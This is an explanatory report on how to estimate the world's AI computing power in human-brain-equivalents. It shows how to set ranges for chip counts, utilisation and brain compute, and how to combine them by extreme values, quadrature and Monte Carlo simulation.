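# Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis in order-of-magnitude estimates of computing power and brain-equivalents

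## What these estimates are and why their uncertainty matters

An estimate in brain-equivalents expresses an amount of computing power as a number of human brains. The calculation starts with a stock of hardware, such as all the AI chips now running, or a supply of energy that could run such chips. The number of arithmetic operations per second it could deliver is then divided by the number that would be enough to match one brain. Nobody knows these quantities precisely, and the figure for the brain is the least certain. Uncertainty analysis estimates how far off the answer could be, and sensitivity analysis identifies which inputs account for most of the possible error.

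### Who has made such estimates

The roboticist Hans Moravec began estimating the brain's computing power in the early 1970s, when the mainframe available to him was far too slow even for simple machine vision. He recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that he first compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and arrived at about a trillion operations per second. In the mid-1980s he started again from the retina, scaled up to the whole brain by the number of neurons, and got ten trillion. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got a hundred trillion. His estimate thus rose a hundredfold in about twenty-five years, and the last tenfold increase came from changing the scaling rule.

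Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist, turned the figure for one brain into a head count. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, imagined a future desktop machine performing ten trillion trillion gate operations per second and, given suitable software, equated it with "a billion to a trillion human beings". Those two ends differ by a factor of a thousand, and so do the ends of Merkle's range for the brain, from ten trillion to ten thousand trillion operations per second. Dividing the machine's rate by each end gives exactly a trillion and a billion. (The division also treats the switching of a logic gate as equal to an operation in the brain, although a gate does much less.)

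In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2005) assumed that one brain performs ten thousand trillion calculations per second and multiplied this by ten billion people. He forecast that $1,000 would buy this much computing power, which he called "one human race capability", around 2049.

The current forms of the question come from two 2026 papers. One of Shiller's two approaches in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) starts from projections of the world's AI chips, but its unit is a certain kind of AI system, not a brain. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, starts from energy and calculates how many brains' worth of computation the power supply of a planet or a star could support.

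### The terms

Numbers this large are easier to compare by counting their zeros. In this report, 1e15 means a 1 followed by fifteen zeros, and 2e15 is twice that. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so 1e13 and 1e15 are two OOM apart. If an estimate is uncertain by plus or minus 1 OOM, the true value may be up to ten times larger or smaller.

A logarithmic scale gives every factor of ten the same length, so the step from 10 to 100 takes up as much room as the step from 1 million to 10 million. The middle of a range therefore depends on the scale. On an ordinary scale, the middle of the range from 1e13 to 1e17 is about 5e16, which is half the upper end and 5,000 times the lower end. On a logarithmic scale, it is 1e15, a factor of 100 from either end. The half-width of that range, which is half the distance between its ends in orders of magnitude (OOM), is 2.

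The usual measure of computing rate is FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is an addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers, so a machine that adds a million pairs of them every second runs at 1e6 FLOP/s. Moravec's instructions, Merkle's synapse operations and Kurzweil's calculations are less precisely defined and convert into FLOP/s only roughly, which is one reason a factor of two or three between their figures means little.

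Brain compute (C_brain) is the number of FLOP/s assumed to be enough to match one human brain under a stated definition of "match". A brain-equivalent is computing capacity equal to C_brain. If C_brain is 1e15 FLOP/s, a machine delivering 3e15 FLOP/s supplies three brain-equivalents. The unit measures computing capacity, as horsepower measures engine power, and does not indicate whether a machine has a mind.

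A chain is a formula that multiplies and divides several estimated quantities to reach a result. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, gives a short example. The retina makes about a million edge and motion detections at a time and repeats them ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1e6 × 10 × 100 = 1e9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes 1e14 instructions per second. If the true ratio were 10,000, the answer would be 1e13, because a tenfold error in the ratio carries through in full to the result.

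### The running example

How many brain-equivalents could the world's AI chips supply at the end of 2025? The chain has four inputs:

Brain-equivalents = number of chips × peak rate per chip × utilisation ÷ C_brain

The number of chips comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI. Because chips differ in speed, Epoch AI counts them in H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's widely used data-centre chip. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the operating stock at about 16 million H100-equivalents, assuming that a chip goes into service one quarter after its sale. The peak rate comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, which defines one H100-equivalent as 1,979 trillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision number format. The example rounds this to 2e15.

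Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that real work achieves. Its range, 0.1 to 0.5, is a working assumption, and the central value of 0.22 is the geometric mean of its endpoints. Sharma likewise sets sustained performance well below manufacturers' peak figures, because real workloads have to move data and wait for memory. The brain figure comes from Carlsmith (2020), who finds estimates from 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s plausible in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*

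| Input | Central value | Range | Half-width (OOM) | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips (H100-equivalents) | 1.6e7 | 1.3e7 to 2.0e7 | 0.1 | Epoch AI |
| Peak rate per chip (FLOP/s) | 2e15 | none, fixed by definition | 0 | Epoch AI |
| Utilisation | 0.22 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.35 | Assumption |
| C_brain (FLOP/s) | 1e15 | 1e13 to 1e17 | 2 | Carlsmith |

Sixteen million chips at 2e15 FLOP/s each have a combined peak of 3.2e22 FLOP/s. At a utilisation of 0.22, they deliver about 7e21 FLOP/s. Dividing this by 1e15 FLOP/s per brain gives the central result of about 7 million brain-equivalents.

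The ranges need a common meaning before anyone can combine them. The example assumes, for illustration, that each is a 90% range, so the true value has a 5% chance of lying below it and a 5% chance of lying above it. Epoch AI describes scenarios for the delay between sale and operation, and Carlsmith calls a span of estimates plausible, but neither presents its range as a 90% range.

### Why the central result misleads

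The literature on the brain gives no grounds for treating seven million as accurate to within a few per cent, or even to within half, though a reader who sees the number alone will probably do so. AI Impacts, a research group concerned with the future of AI, surveyed published estimates in *Brain performance in FLOPS* and found answers from 1e12 to 1e28 FLOP/s, a span of sixteen OOM for a single input.

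Much of the upper part comes from work on brain emulation, which means copying a brain in software. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, estimated the computing power needed at different levels of detail, and AI Impacts quotes their figures for the three levels that participants in their workshop thought most plausible. The lowest level treats the brain as a network of neurons that send pulses, the next adds the cells' electrical behaviour, and the highest adds their chemistry. If the hardware in the running example stays at 7e21 FLOP/s, the choice of estimate changes the count as follows.

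| C_brain (FLOP/s) | Where the figure comes from | Brain-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 1e12 | Lowest estimate reported by AI Impacts | 7 billion |
| 1e15 | Central value of the running example | 7 million |
| 1e18 | Sandberg and Bostrom, network of spiking neurons | 7,000 |
| 1e22 | Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical behaviour of cells | 0.7 |
| 1e25 | Sandberg and Bostrom, cell chemistry | 0.0007 |
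| 1e28 | Highest estimate reported by AI Impacts | 0.0000007 |

The same chips supply almost one brain-equivalent for every person alive, or less than a millionth of a single one.

However, the sixteen OOM should not be read as the uncertainty of the result. AI Impacts states that it has not substantially reviewed the literature since 2015, that it did not check the older estimates it reproduces from Sandberg and Bostrom, and that some of them do not look credible even on the surface. More importantly, the estimates answer different questions. Simulating the chemistry of every cell takes far more computation than performing the tasks a brain performs, so figures for the first do not belong in an estimate of the second. K. Eric Drexler, whom AI Impacts also cites, compared narrow AI tasks with the corresponding neural tasks and concluded that the brain's basic functional capacity lies below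 1e15 FLOP/s. This is more than ten OOM below the figure for cell chemistry, but the two results can both be right.

The survey also includes AI Impacts' own conversion. It starts from an estimate of the rate at which signals pass along the brain's connections, then applies the ratio between the equivalent rate and FLOP/s in eight supercomputers, which gives about 9e15 to 3.4e17 FLOP/s. AI Impacts has not investigated whether this ratio holds for brains. If it doesn't, the true value could lie well outside the range, so even a fairly narrow published range may not account for the largest source of uncertainty.

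Fixing the definition of "match" removes a good part of the spread, but a large spread remains. As C_brain rises from 1e13 to 1e17, the range in the running example, the count falls from 700 million to 70,000. If C_brain is held at 1e15, the count is about 2.5 million with the fewest chips and the lowest utilisation, and about 20 million with the most chips and the highest utilisation. All the hardware inputs together therefore change the count by a factor of eight, while C_brain alone changes it by a factor of ten thousand.

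### Uncertainty analysis and sensitivity analysis

Uncertainty analysis determines how uncertain a result is. For the running example, it yields a range around 7 million and a statement of how likely the true value is to fall inside it. Sensitivity analysis identifies which inputs make the result uncertain. According to the online guide *Sensitivity Analysis*, the most widely used definition comes from Saltelli and colleagues, who define it as apportioning the uncertainty in a model's output to the different sources of uncertainty in its inputs.

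Uncertainty analysis and sensitivity analysis serve different decisions, although they are easily confused because both start from the same ranges. The claim that the world's chips supply fewer brain-equivalents than there are people needs an uncertainty analysis, because it depends on the upper end of the result. Sensitivity analysis helps a researcher decide which input to study to improve the estimate. If the researcher spent a month establishing that utilisation is exactly 0.22, the range of the result would hardly change, because the range for C_brain is so much wider. Narrowing C_brain to within one order of magnitude either way would help far more, although this may not be achievable in a month, or even in ten years.

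If a result is given only as "7 million, give or take two orders of magnitude", readers can see how reliable it is, but a critic can't tell which input to dispute. A ranking of inputs without a range would identify C_brain as the weak point, but readers wouldn't know whether the count could be as low as 70,000.

The estimator first sets ranges for the chips and their utilisation, then carries them through the chain together with Carlsmith's range for the brain. The estimator then decides whether to quote a central value, a range or both, does a sensitivity analysis, and makes the comparison that usually prompted the estimate, for instance with the number of people alive. The same steps can be used to check someone else's chain, with Sharma's paper as the example. Finally, the estimator writes up the result so that a reader can check it.

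## Setting ranges for the computing hardware

The hardware inputs are based on more reliable data than the figure for the brain, because companies report chip sales in their accounts and manufacturers publish the speed of each model. Most problems come from combining mismatched figures, such as the number of chips sold and a speed that only working chips reach, and widening the range does not correct this kind of error.

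### The number of chips

Few companies disclose how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI mostly estimates the number from revenue. For Nvidia, it splits quarterly revenue from computing products among chip models, using the company's comments to investors, and divides each part by an estimated price. Epoch AI estimates that the H100 and the closely related H200 sold for $25,000 to $32,000 in 2024, so a billion dollars of sales corresponds to roughly 31,000 to 40,000 chips.

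Epoch AI uses different methods for other chipmakers. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and buys them through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's accounts and the chips' price from production cost and profit margin. For Huawei, it combines outside analysts' estimates, and for Amazon, it relies mainly on one statement by the company.

When inputs are uncertain, Epoch AI draws their values at random many times (a Monte Carlo simulation, explained in the next section). It then reports the median and a 90% range, from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

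A row from the sales data shows the format. For the A100, Nvidia's leading AI chip before the H100, Epoch AI gives a median of 147,645 units in the first quarter of 2022, with percentiles of 113,423 and 191,482. The half-width follows from the two ends:

(log₁₀ 191,482 − log₁₀ 113,423) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.11 OOM

The lower end is the median divided by about 1.3, and the upper end is the median multiplied by about 1.3, so the range is almost symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI marks the row as incomplete because Nvidia's fiscal quarter began on 31 January and sales from the preceding thirty days are missing. At an even rate of sales, the full calendar quarter would come to about 220,000 chips, well above the 95th percentile. The range allows for errors in revenue and price, but not for the missing month.

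Later disclosures make it possible to check the method. Nvidia's chief executive said that up to October 2025 the company had sold, outside China, 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of its successor, Blackwell. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, so the larger error is about 15%. The estimate for Amazon's Trainium2, a chip without separate revenue figures, was less accurate. Epoch AI published an estimate of 2.5 million chips in January 2026, and Amazon disclosed 1.4 million a month later, so the estimate was too high by a factor of 1.8, or 0.25 OOM.

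According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of its ranges extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, a half-width of 0.18 OOM. A world total can have a narrower range than its parts because independent errors partly cancel in the sum. An error in a shared assumption, such as the price of a widely sold chip, does not cancel.

### The peak rate per chip

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) converts chip counts into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit rate by the H100's and multiplying the ratio by the number of chips. One Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents and one Amazon Trainium2 as about 0.66. The 147,645 A100s come to 46,554 H100-equivalents.

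The definition fixes the peak rate in the running example, but Epoch AI points out that chips with the same peak rate differ in memory, data transfer speed and software quality. One H100-equivalent may therefore be more useful than another for a given job. The conversion works best for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck, and is less reliable for inference, which means running a finished model.

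Recent data suggest that the gap is large. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that capacity for agentic inference, in which a model carries out multi-step tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure uses an index that also includes memory and communication between chips. By that index, an average H100-equivalent became about 1.8 times as useful for agentic inference that year, although its peak rate is the same by definition.

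### Numerical precision

A format with more bits stores each number more precisely but makes arithmetic slower. Epoch AI notes that the peak rate is usually inversely proportional to the number of bits, so an H100 performs about 1e15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, half its 8-bit rate. If utilisation stays at 0.22, switching from 8-bit to 16-bit lowers the estimate in the running example by 0.3 OOM, from 7 million brain-equivalents to 3.5 million.

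Switching from 8-bit to 16-bit arithmetic hardly changes the number of H100-equivalents, because other chips slow down in about the same proportion as the H100. *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024) uses 16-bit arithmetic, and later counts use 8-bit. The counts are broadly comparable, but each H100-equivalent in the earlier one represents half as many operations per second.

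Errors arise when the peak rate and the utilisation refer to different number formats. Suppose a training run achieves 40% of the 16-bit peak, or 4e14 FLOP/s per chip. Multiplying 0.4 by the 8-bit peak would give 8e14 FLOP/s, twice the true rate, because the run achieves only 20% of the 8-bit peak.

Epoch AI chose 8-bit formats because it understands that they are now common for both inference and training at the major laboratories. The choice is harder to justify for brain-equivalents because there is no agreed number of bits for an operation in the brain. An estimator can either choose one format and state it, as the running example does, or widen the range by 0.3 OOM in one direction.

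### Utilisation

In the running example, the utilisation of chips already in service accounts for both time spent waiting for data and time idle between jobs.

Utilisation is the weakest hardware input. Epoch AI counts capacity as used if a developer has access to it, even when some of it is idle, and does not model actual utilisation. A measurement from one well-tuned training run would not supply the figure either, because the estimate requires an average over all the world's AI chips, including those running small models when demand is low.

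Splitting the input into two parts gives a rough test:

Utilisation = share of time at work × share of peak reached while working

If chips are in use 80% of the time, a utilisation of 0.5 requires them to average 63% of their 8-bit peak during that time. Any job in 16-bit arithmetic is limited to about half that peak, so a world average above 0.5 seems unlikely. At the lower end, chips in use half the time at a fifth of their peak give 0.1. Lower values are plausible, especially where memory access slows inference.

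The average also depends on the mix of work. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's computing went to research and development in 2025. If, for illustration, training and research achieve 0.35 and inference achieves 0.1, an even split averages about 0.22, the central value of the example, and a fleet with 80% inference averages 0.15. Because both rates are assumed, the match with the central value isn't evidence for it, but the calculation shows why a growing share of inference would lower the average.

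On these grounds, the upper end of the range looks safe, but the lower end looks too high. A more cautious range would be 0.05 to 0.5, with a half-width of 0.5 OOM and a geometric mean of 0.16. Using it would lower the result from 7 million to about 5 million brain-equivalents. The running example keeps 0.1 to 0.5 because the brain figure is far less certain. The difference would matter more in a comparison between two chip fleets, where the brain figure cancels out.

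### The share of chips in operation

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total, according to Epoch AI. Some of these were still in transit, in storage or awaiting installation. How many depends on the delay and on how fast the stock is growing. If the stock grows by a factor g each year and every chip takes L quarters to enter service, then

Share in operation = g^(−L/4)

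The stock roughly tripled in 2025. With g = 3, a lag of one quarter leaves 76% of the chips in operation and a lag of two quarters leaves 58%. Epoch AI uses the actual sales figures and arrives at about 16 million and 12 million chips, or 80% and 60%.

There is little direct evidence on the lag. In May 2025, the cloud company CoreWeave said it took about three months from delivery to start earning money from the hardware, and later that year it said weeks. But overheating racks reportedly delayed many of Nvidia's new systems for months in early 2025. Epoch AI assumes a lag of half a quarter to two quarters. It also warns that using a single typical lag can be misleading, because chips put into service right away make up a disproportionate share of a fast-growing fleet.

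The running example uses a range of 13 to 20 million, a half-width of 0.1 OOM. The upper end assumes no lag, and the lower end is above the 12 million that a two-quarter lag implies. Uncertainty about the lag therefore takes up the whole range, leaving no room for errors in the sales count. A half-width of 0.2 OOM, or 10 to 25 million, would reflect the uncertainty better, but the example keeps 0.1 for simplicity.

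The date of the count can matter more than its range. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, but Nvidia's figures in that month's sales file end on 26 October 2025. The figure of 20 million, from May 2026, covers sales to the end of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. If sales in 2025 came to 13 million, as a tripling of the stock implies, that pace would add about 33 million in 2026 and bring total sales to around 50 million. By this extrapolation, a count that is one year out of date would be too low by about 0.4 OOM.

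### Estimates that start from energy

An estimate that begins with a power supply needs no chip count. Since a watt is one joule per second, the chain becomes

Computing rate = power in watts × peak operations per joule × utilisation

Operations per joule depend on which equipment the power figure includes. A data centre powers servers, networks and cooling as well as the processors. Its power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the site's total power divided by the power of its computing equipment, so a PUE of 1.3 means that cooling and other losses add 30% to the equipment's power. The following figures for the H100 combine power data from Epoch AI with the chip's 8-bit peak rate.

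| What the power figure includes | Watts per H100 | Peak operations per joule |
|---|---|---|
| Chip only | 700 | 2.8e12 |
| Chip and its share of the server | 1,275 | 1.6e12 |
| All computing equipment | 1,453 | 1.4e12 |
| Whole site, PUE 1.1 to 1.7 | 1,600 to 2,470 | 0.8e12 to 1.2e12 |

A one-gigawatt site filled with H100s, with a PUE near the middle of that range, would perform about 1e12 operations per joule, giving a peak of 1e21 FLOP/s. With a utilisation of 0.22 and a C_brain of 1e15, it would supply about 220,000 brain-equivalents. Using the efficiency of the bare chip instead would give about 620,000.

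The PUE range has a half-width of just under 0.1 OOM. Chip generation matters slightly more. Nvidia's GB200 delivers 2.53 H100-equivalents and its computing equipment draws 2,090 watts, which gives 2.4e12 operations per joule, compared with 1.4e12 for the H100. A range for today's hardware should therefore cover a mix of generations. An estimate about future hardware needs a far wider range because no such data exist for it.

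### Common mistakes

Some errors change the result by a known factor, and a reader can look for them before arguing about any of the ranges. In the running example they have these effects:

| Calculation | Brain-equivalents | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| As in the running example | 7 million | 1 |
| Peak rate instead of sustained rate | 32 million | 4.5 |
| "Sparse" peak instead of dense peak | 14 million | 2 |
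| Sparse peak with no utilisation | 64 million | 9 |
| Operating lag applied twice | 5.6 million | 0.8 |

Manufacturers often advertise a "sparse" rate, which applies only when half the numbers in one part of the calculation are zeros, arranged in a regular pattern that lets the chip skip them. Skipping them doubles the nominal speed, but ordinary "dense" calculations don't benefit. The H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second is a dense figure, so a figure near 4,000 trillion for the same chip and format is probably the sparse rate.

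Counting an overhead twice is harder to spot, because each step looks reasonable by itself. The figure of sixteen million chips already covers only operating chips, so multiplying it by 0.8 to exclude chips not yet installed removes them a second time. The same error can occur with power figures. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity for the end of 2025 without specifying whether this included cooling. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that it covers computing equipment only. If so, dividing by a PUE of 1.1 to 1.7 would deduct cooling that the figure never included, making the estimate too low by the same factor.

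Double counting can also inflate the stock. Nvidia's figure of 6 million Blackwell GPUs is equivalent to 3 million complete chips because, as Epoch AI explains, Nvidia counted each of the two pieces of silicon in a chip package as a GPU. Rented chips can also be counted twice, once for the owner and once for the user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their capacity, which was about 2.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 by Epoch AI's central estimates, and those chips are already in the owners' totals. Adding them to the 16 million would raise the world total by 18%, or about 0.07 OOM, when the example allows 0.1 OOM for the whole count.

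## Carrying the ranges through the chain

Each input of the running example now has a range. To turn these into a single range for the number of brain-equivalents, the estimator has to decide what each range means and choose a rule for combining them. The rules come from metrology, the science of measurement. Its standard guide to uncertainty is JCGM 100, from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2008). The International Organization of Legal Metrology reprinted the guide's supplement on simulation, JCGM 101, as *Evaluation of measurement data* (OIML, 2008). Many of the worked examples in these guides concern laboratory standards with errors of a few parts per million, but the same rules work for errors of a factor of 100 if the estimator uses logarithms.

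### What probability a range holds

The range from 1e13 to 1e17 means little until the estimator states how likely it is to contain the true C_brain. With that probability, and assuming a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the estimator can convert the half-width into a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. JCGM divides the half-width by 1.64 for a 90% range and by 2.58 for a 99% range. If the range has a two-thirds chance of containing the true value, the standard deviation is about equal to the half-width, because about two thirds of a bell curve lies within one standard deviation of its centre. For a 50% range, the standard deviation is 1.48 times the half-width.

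In the running example, where all ranges count as 90% ranges, the standard deviations are 0.06 OOM for the number of chips, 0.21 for utilisation and 1.22 for C_brain. The table shows how the result changes if the range for C_brain covers a probability other than 90%. The last column includes the hardware ranges.

| Chance that C_brain lies between 1e13 and 1e17 | Standard deviation (OOM) | Half-width of its 90% range (OOM) | 90% range for brain-equivalents |
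|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.78 | 1.3 | 340,000 to 150 million |
| 90% | 1.22 | 2.0 | 70,000 to 800 million |
| Two in three | 2.0 | 3.3 | 3,500 to 14 billion |
| 50% | 3.0 | 4.9 | 100 to 500 billion |

Since Carlsmith attaches no probability to the range, a reader could defend any of these rows.

A 90% range may also contain the true value less than 90% of the time. The estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 chips was too high by a factor of 1.8, so a range extending by the typical factor of 1.5 would have missed the true figure. Epoch AI modelled OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2024 in two ways. Disclosed electrical power gave 384,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 276,000 to 485,000. Reported spending on cloud computing gave 506,000, which is outside that range. The spending model's wider range overlaps the other, and the two methods nearly agree for the end of 2025, so the gap does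 not prove an error, but it does show that a range built from one method covers only the errors its makers considered within that method.

Two cases cannot establish how often such ranges fail. Estimators can test their own calibration, meaning how well their stated probabilities match actual results, by writing 90% ranges for twenty quantities and then looking up the answers. Two misses would be normal. If the ranges were true 90% ranges and the questions were unrelated, six or more misses would occur in only about one in ninety such tests, so a result like that would be a good reason to widen future ranges. The test works better for chip prices than for C_brain, because nobody can look up the true value of C_brain.

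### The shape of the distribution

The estimator must also choose how to spread the probability over the possible values. A lognormal distribution is a bell curve on the logarithmic scale and has no fixed limits. A log-uniform distribution gives every factor of ten between two limits the same probability and rules out anything beyond them. A triangular distribution on the logarithmic scale also has limits, but its probability rises steadily from each limit to a peak in the middle. JCGM recommends a uniform shape when only the limits are known and considers a triangular one more realistic when values near the limits seem less likely than those near the midpoint.

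The next table applies all three to C_brain and keeps the hardware inputs lognormal.

| Shape for C_brain | Meaning of 1e13 and 1e17 | Chance that C_brain is within a factor of ten of 1e15 | Half-width of the result's 90% range (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 5th and 95th percentiles | 59% | 2.03 |
| Log-uniform | 5th and 95th percentiles | 45% | 2.02 |
| Triangular | 5th and 95th percentiles | 57% | 2.03 |
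| Log-uniform | Absolute limits | 50% | 1.83 |
| Triangular | Absolute limits | 75% | 1.41 |

The shape of each distribution hardly affects the width of the result as long as the ends of the range keep the same meaning. Treating those ends as absolute limits has a much larger effect. With triangular distributions, doing so narrows the result to between about 280,000 and 180 million brain-equivalents, without any new information about the brain.

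Uncertainty about the limits of a range adds little to the standard deviation. OIML gives a formula for a uniform distribution with uncertain limits, provided that both limits move outwards or inwards together. If each limit of the log-uniform range could be off by one order of magnitude, the standard deviation would rise only from 1.15 to 1.20 OOM.

A uniform distribution on the ordinary scale is a worse choice. It gives equal probability to intervals of equal width, so 90% of the values between 1e13 and 1e17 lie above 1e16 and only 1% lie below 1e15. The median of C_brain becomes about 5e16, and the median result falls from 7 million to about 140,000 brain-equivalents. This mistake is easy to make in a spreadsheet, because the standard random-number function draws uniformly on the ordinary scale.

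The lognormal distribution in the running example puts the probability that C_brain exceeds 1e21 FLOP/s below one in a million. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that the brain's abilities require more than that, but by "unlikely" he means a probability below 10%. If the true probability were 6%, the lower end of the 90% range would fall from 70,000 brain-equivalents to about seven or fewer. The running example therefore fits the range Carlsmith finds plausible better than the full range of values he doesn't rule out.

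A mixture distribution can handle possibilities of this kind. The estimator assigns a probability and a separate distribution to each case, then samples from each distribution in proportion to its case's probability. Epoch AI does this for OpenAI's disclosed power figure, which may or may not include cooling. A single bell curve would put much of its probability on values between the two cases, which are unlikely under either interpretation.

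### Why multiplication becomes addition

The logarithm of a number, in base ten, is the power of ten that equals it. The logarithm of 100 is 2 and that of 1,000 is 3, and their product, 100,000, has a logarithm of 5. Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, and dividing subtracts them. For the running example,

log(brain-equivalents) = log(chips) + log(peak rate) + log(utilisation) − log(C_brain)

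which gives 7.20 + 15.30 − 0.66 − 15.00 = 6.84. Ten to the power 6.84 is about 7 million, as before.

Errors add in the same way. Suppose the true number of chips is 0.1 OOM above the central value, utilisation is 0.2 OOM below it, and C_brain is 1 OOM above it. The true number of brain-equivalents then differs from the central estimate by 0.1 − 0.2 − 1 = −1.1 OOM, so it is about one thirteenth of the estimate. Dividing by C_brain reverses the sign of its error without changing the size, so a divisor adds as much uncertainty as a multiplier with the same half-width. A squared input adds twice its half-width, because its logarithm enters the sum twice.

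Laboratory scientists usually combine percentage errors instead. JCGM notes that this is an approximation for a product, whereas taking logarithms makes the relation exactly linear. The approximation works well when errors are a few per cent. It fails for C_brain because the range runs from 99% below the central value to 9,900% above it.

### Three ways to combine the ranges

**Multiplying the extremes.** The simplest method gives every input the value that makes the result as small as possible, then the value that makes it as large as possible. With 13 million chips, a utilisation of 0.1 and a C_brain of 1e17, the world's chips supply about 25,000 brain-equivalents. With 20 million chips, a utilisation of 0.5 and a C_brain of 1e13, they supply about 2 billion. On the logarithmic scale the half-widths simply add up:

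0.1 + 0.35 + 2 = 2.45 OOM

If the inputs are independent, the chance that all three lie beyond their unfavourable ends is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. The range from 25,000 to 2 billion therefore holds more than 90% of the probability (about 95%). With ten equally uncertain inputs, the same method would give a range that holds nearly all the probability and is far too wide to call a 90% range.

Multiplying the extremes is the right method when the ends of the ranges are real limits and the estimator needs to know what is possible. It also gives a useful ceiling when nobody knows how strongly the inputs are correlated. If the logarithms of the inputs are jointly normal, meaning that any weighted sum of them is also normal, no correlation can make the 90% range of the result wider than the one found by multiplying the extremes, although less regular patterns of dependence can.

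**Adding in quadrature.** Independent errors sometimes reinforce and sometimes offset each other. If two errors are a and b, the square of their sum is a² + b² + 2ab. When the errors are independent and centred on zero, the product ab is positive as often as negative and averages out to zero. What remains is the average of a² plus the average of b², so the squares of the standard deviations add up. For lognormal 90% ranges, every half-width is 1.64 standard deviations, and the half-widths follow the same rule:

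√(0.1² + 0.35² + 2²) = √4.13 ≈ 2.03 OOM

The 90% range is then about 70,000 to 800 million brain-equivalents. C_brain alone contributes 2 orders of magnitude of uncertainty in each direction, and the hardware inputs add only 0.03.

Combining ranges in quadrature requires that the inputs be independent and that the ranges cover the same probability. An estimator with a 99% range for one input and a 90% range for another must first convert both to standard deviations.

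Epoch AI estimated how much computing power Google DeepMind used at the end of 2025 by multiplying Google's operating chips by DeepMind's share of them. The ranges for these two quantities have half-widths of 0.12 and 0.16 OOM. Combining them in quadrature gives 0.20 OOM, which matches the half-width of the range from Epoch AI's simulation, 1.01 to 2.55 million H100-equivalents. Multiplying the extremes would have given 0.28 OOM.

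**Monte Carlo simulation.** This method replaces the formula for the spread with many repetitions of the calculation itself. Following the procedure in OIML, an estimator would:

1. Choose a distribution for each input and the number of repetitions, say 100,000.
2. Draw one random value for each input.
3. Calculate the number of brain-equivalents from these values.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all the repetitions are complete.
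5. Sort the results and read off the 5,000th and the 95,000th, which mark the 90% range.

One draw might have 17 million chips, a utilisation of 0.31 and a C_brain of 4e13, which gives about 260 million brain-equivalents. Another might have a C_brain of 2e16 and give a few hundred thousand.

For independent lognormal inputs, the simulation agrees with quadrature except for noise from the limited number of draws, because the inputs' logarithms are normally distributed and a sum of independent normal variables is also normal. In the running example, each end of the range typically varies by about 20% between runs with 1,000 draws and by about 2% with 100,000. More draws reduce this noise but don't correct a badly chosen distribution.

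Simulation is worth the extra work when a chain includes additions, limits or unusual distributions. For example, Epoch AI's models add Google's own chips to the Nvidia chips it has bought, and the logarithm of a sum does not split into separate logarithms. OIML warns that the standard formulas may fail when an input without a bell-shaped distribution dominates the result, as C_brain does here. If C_brain is log-uniform with absolute limits, quadrature followed by the usual factor of 1.64 gives a half-width of 1.93 OOM, while the correct value is 1.83. This error is small compared with the uncertainty in the limits.

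The lognormal distribution for utilisation allows impossible values above 1. In the running example, this happens in about one draw in 900, too rarely to affect the result. For a share with a higher central value, the estimator should cut off these values, as Epoch AI does when it restricts some shares to between 0.1 and 0.9.

| Method | Half-width (OOM) | Brain-equivalents | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
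| Multiplying the extremes | 2.45 | 2.5e4 to 2e9 | All inputs reach their unfavourable ends together |
| Quadrature | 2.03 | 7e4 to 8e8 | Independent inputs, roughly lognormal |
| Monte Carlo simulation | 2.03 | 7e4 to 8e8 | The distributions and dependence that the estimator chooses |

### The brain's own chain

The figure for C_brain is itself the result of a chain, based on synapses (the connections between neurons) and spikes (the electrical pulses that neurons send):

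C_brain = number of synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike

Carlsmith uses 1e14 to 1e15 synapses and 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. If the computation for each spike takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the lower ends multiply to 1e13 and the upper ends to 1e17. The half-widths of 0.5, 0.5 and 1 OOM add up to the 2 OOM of the running example, which therefore comes from multiplying the extremes. Quadrature would give

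√(0.5² + 0.5² + 1²) ≈ 1.22 OOM

or a range of about 6e13 to 1.7e16 FLOP/s. Used in the running example, this narrower range would reduce the total half-width to 1.28 OOM, and the result would lie between about 370,000 and 130 million brain-equivalents.

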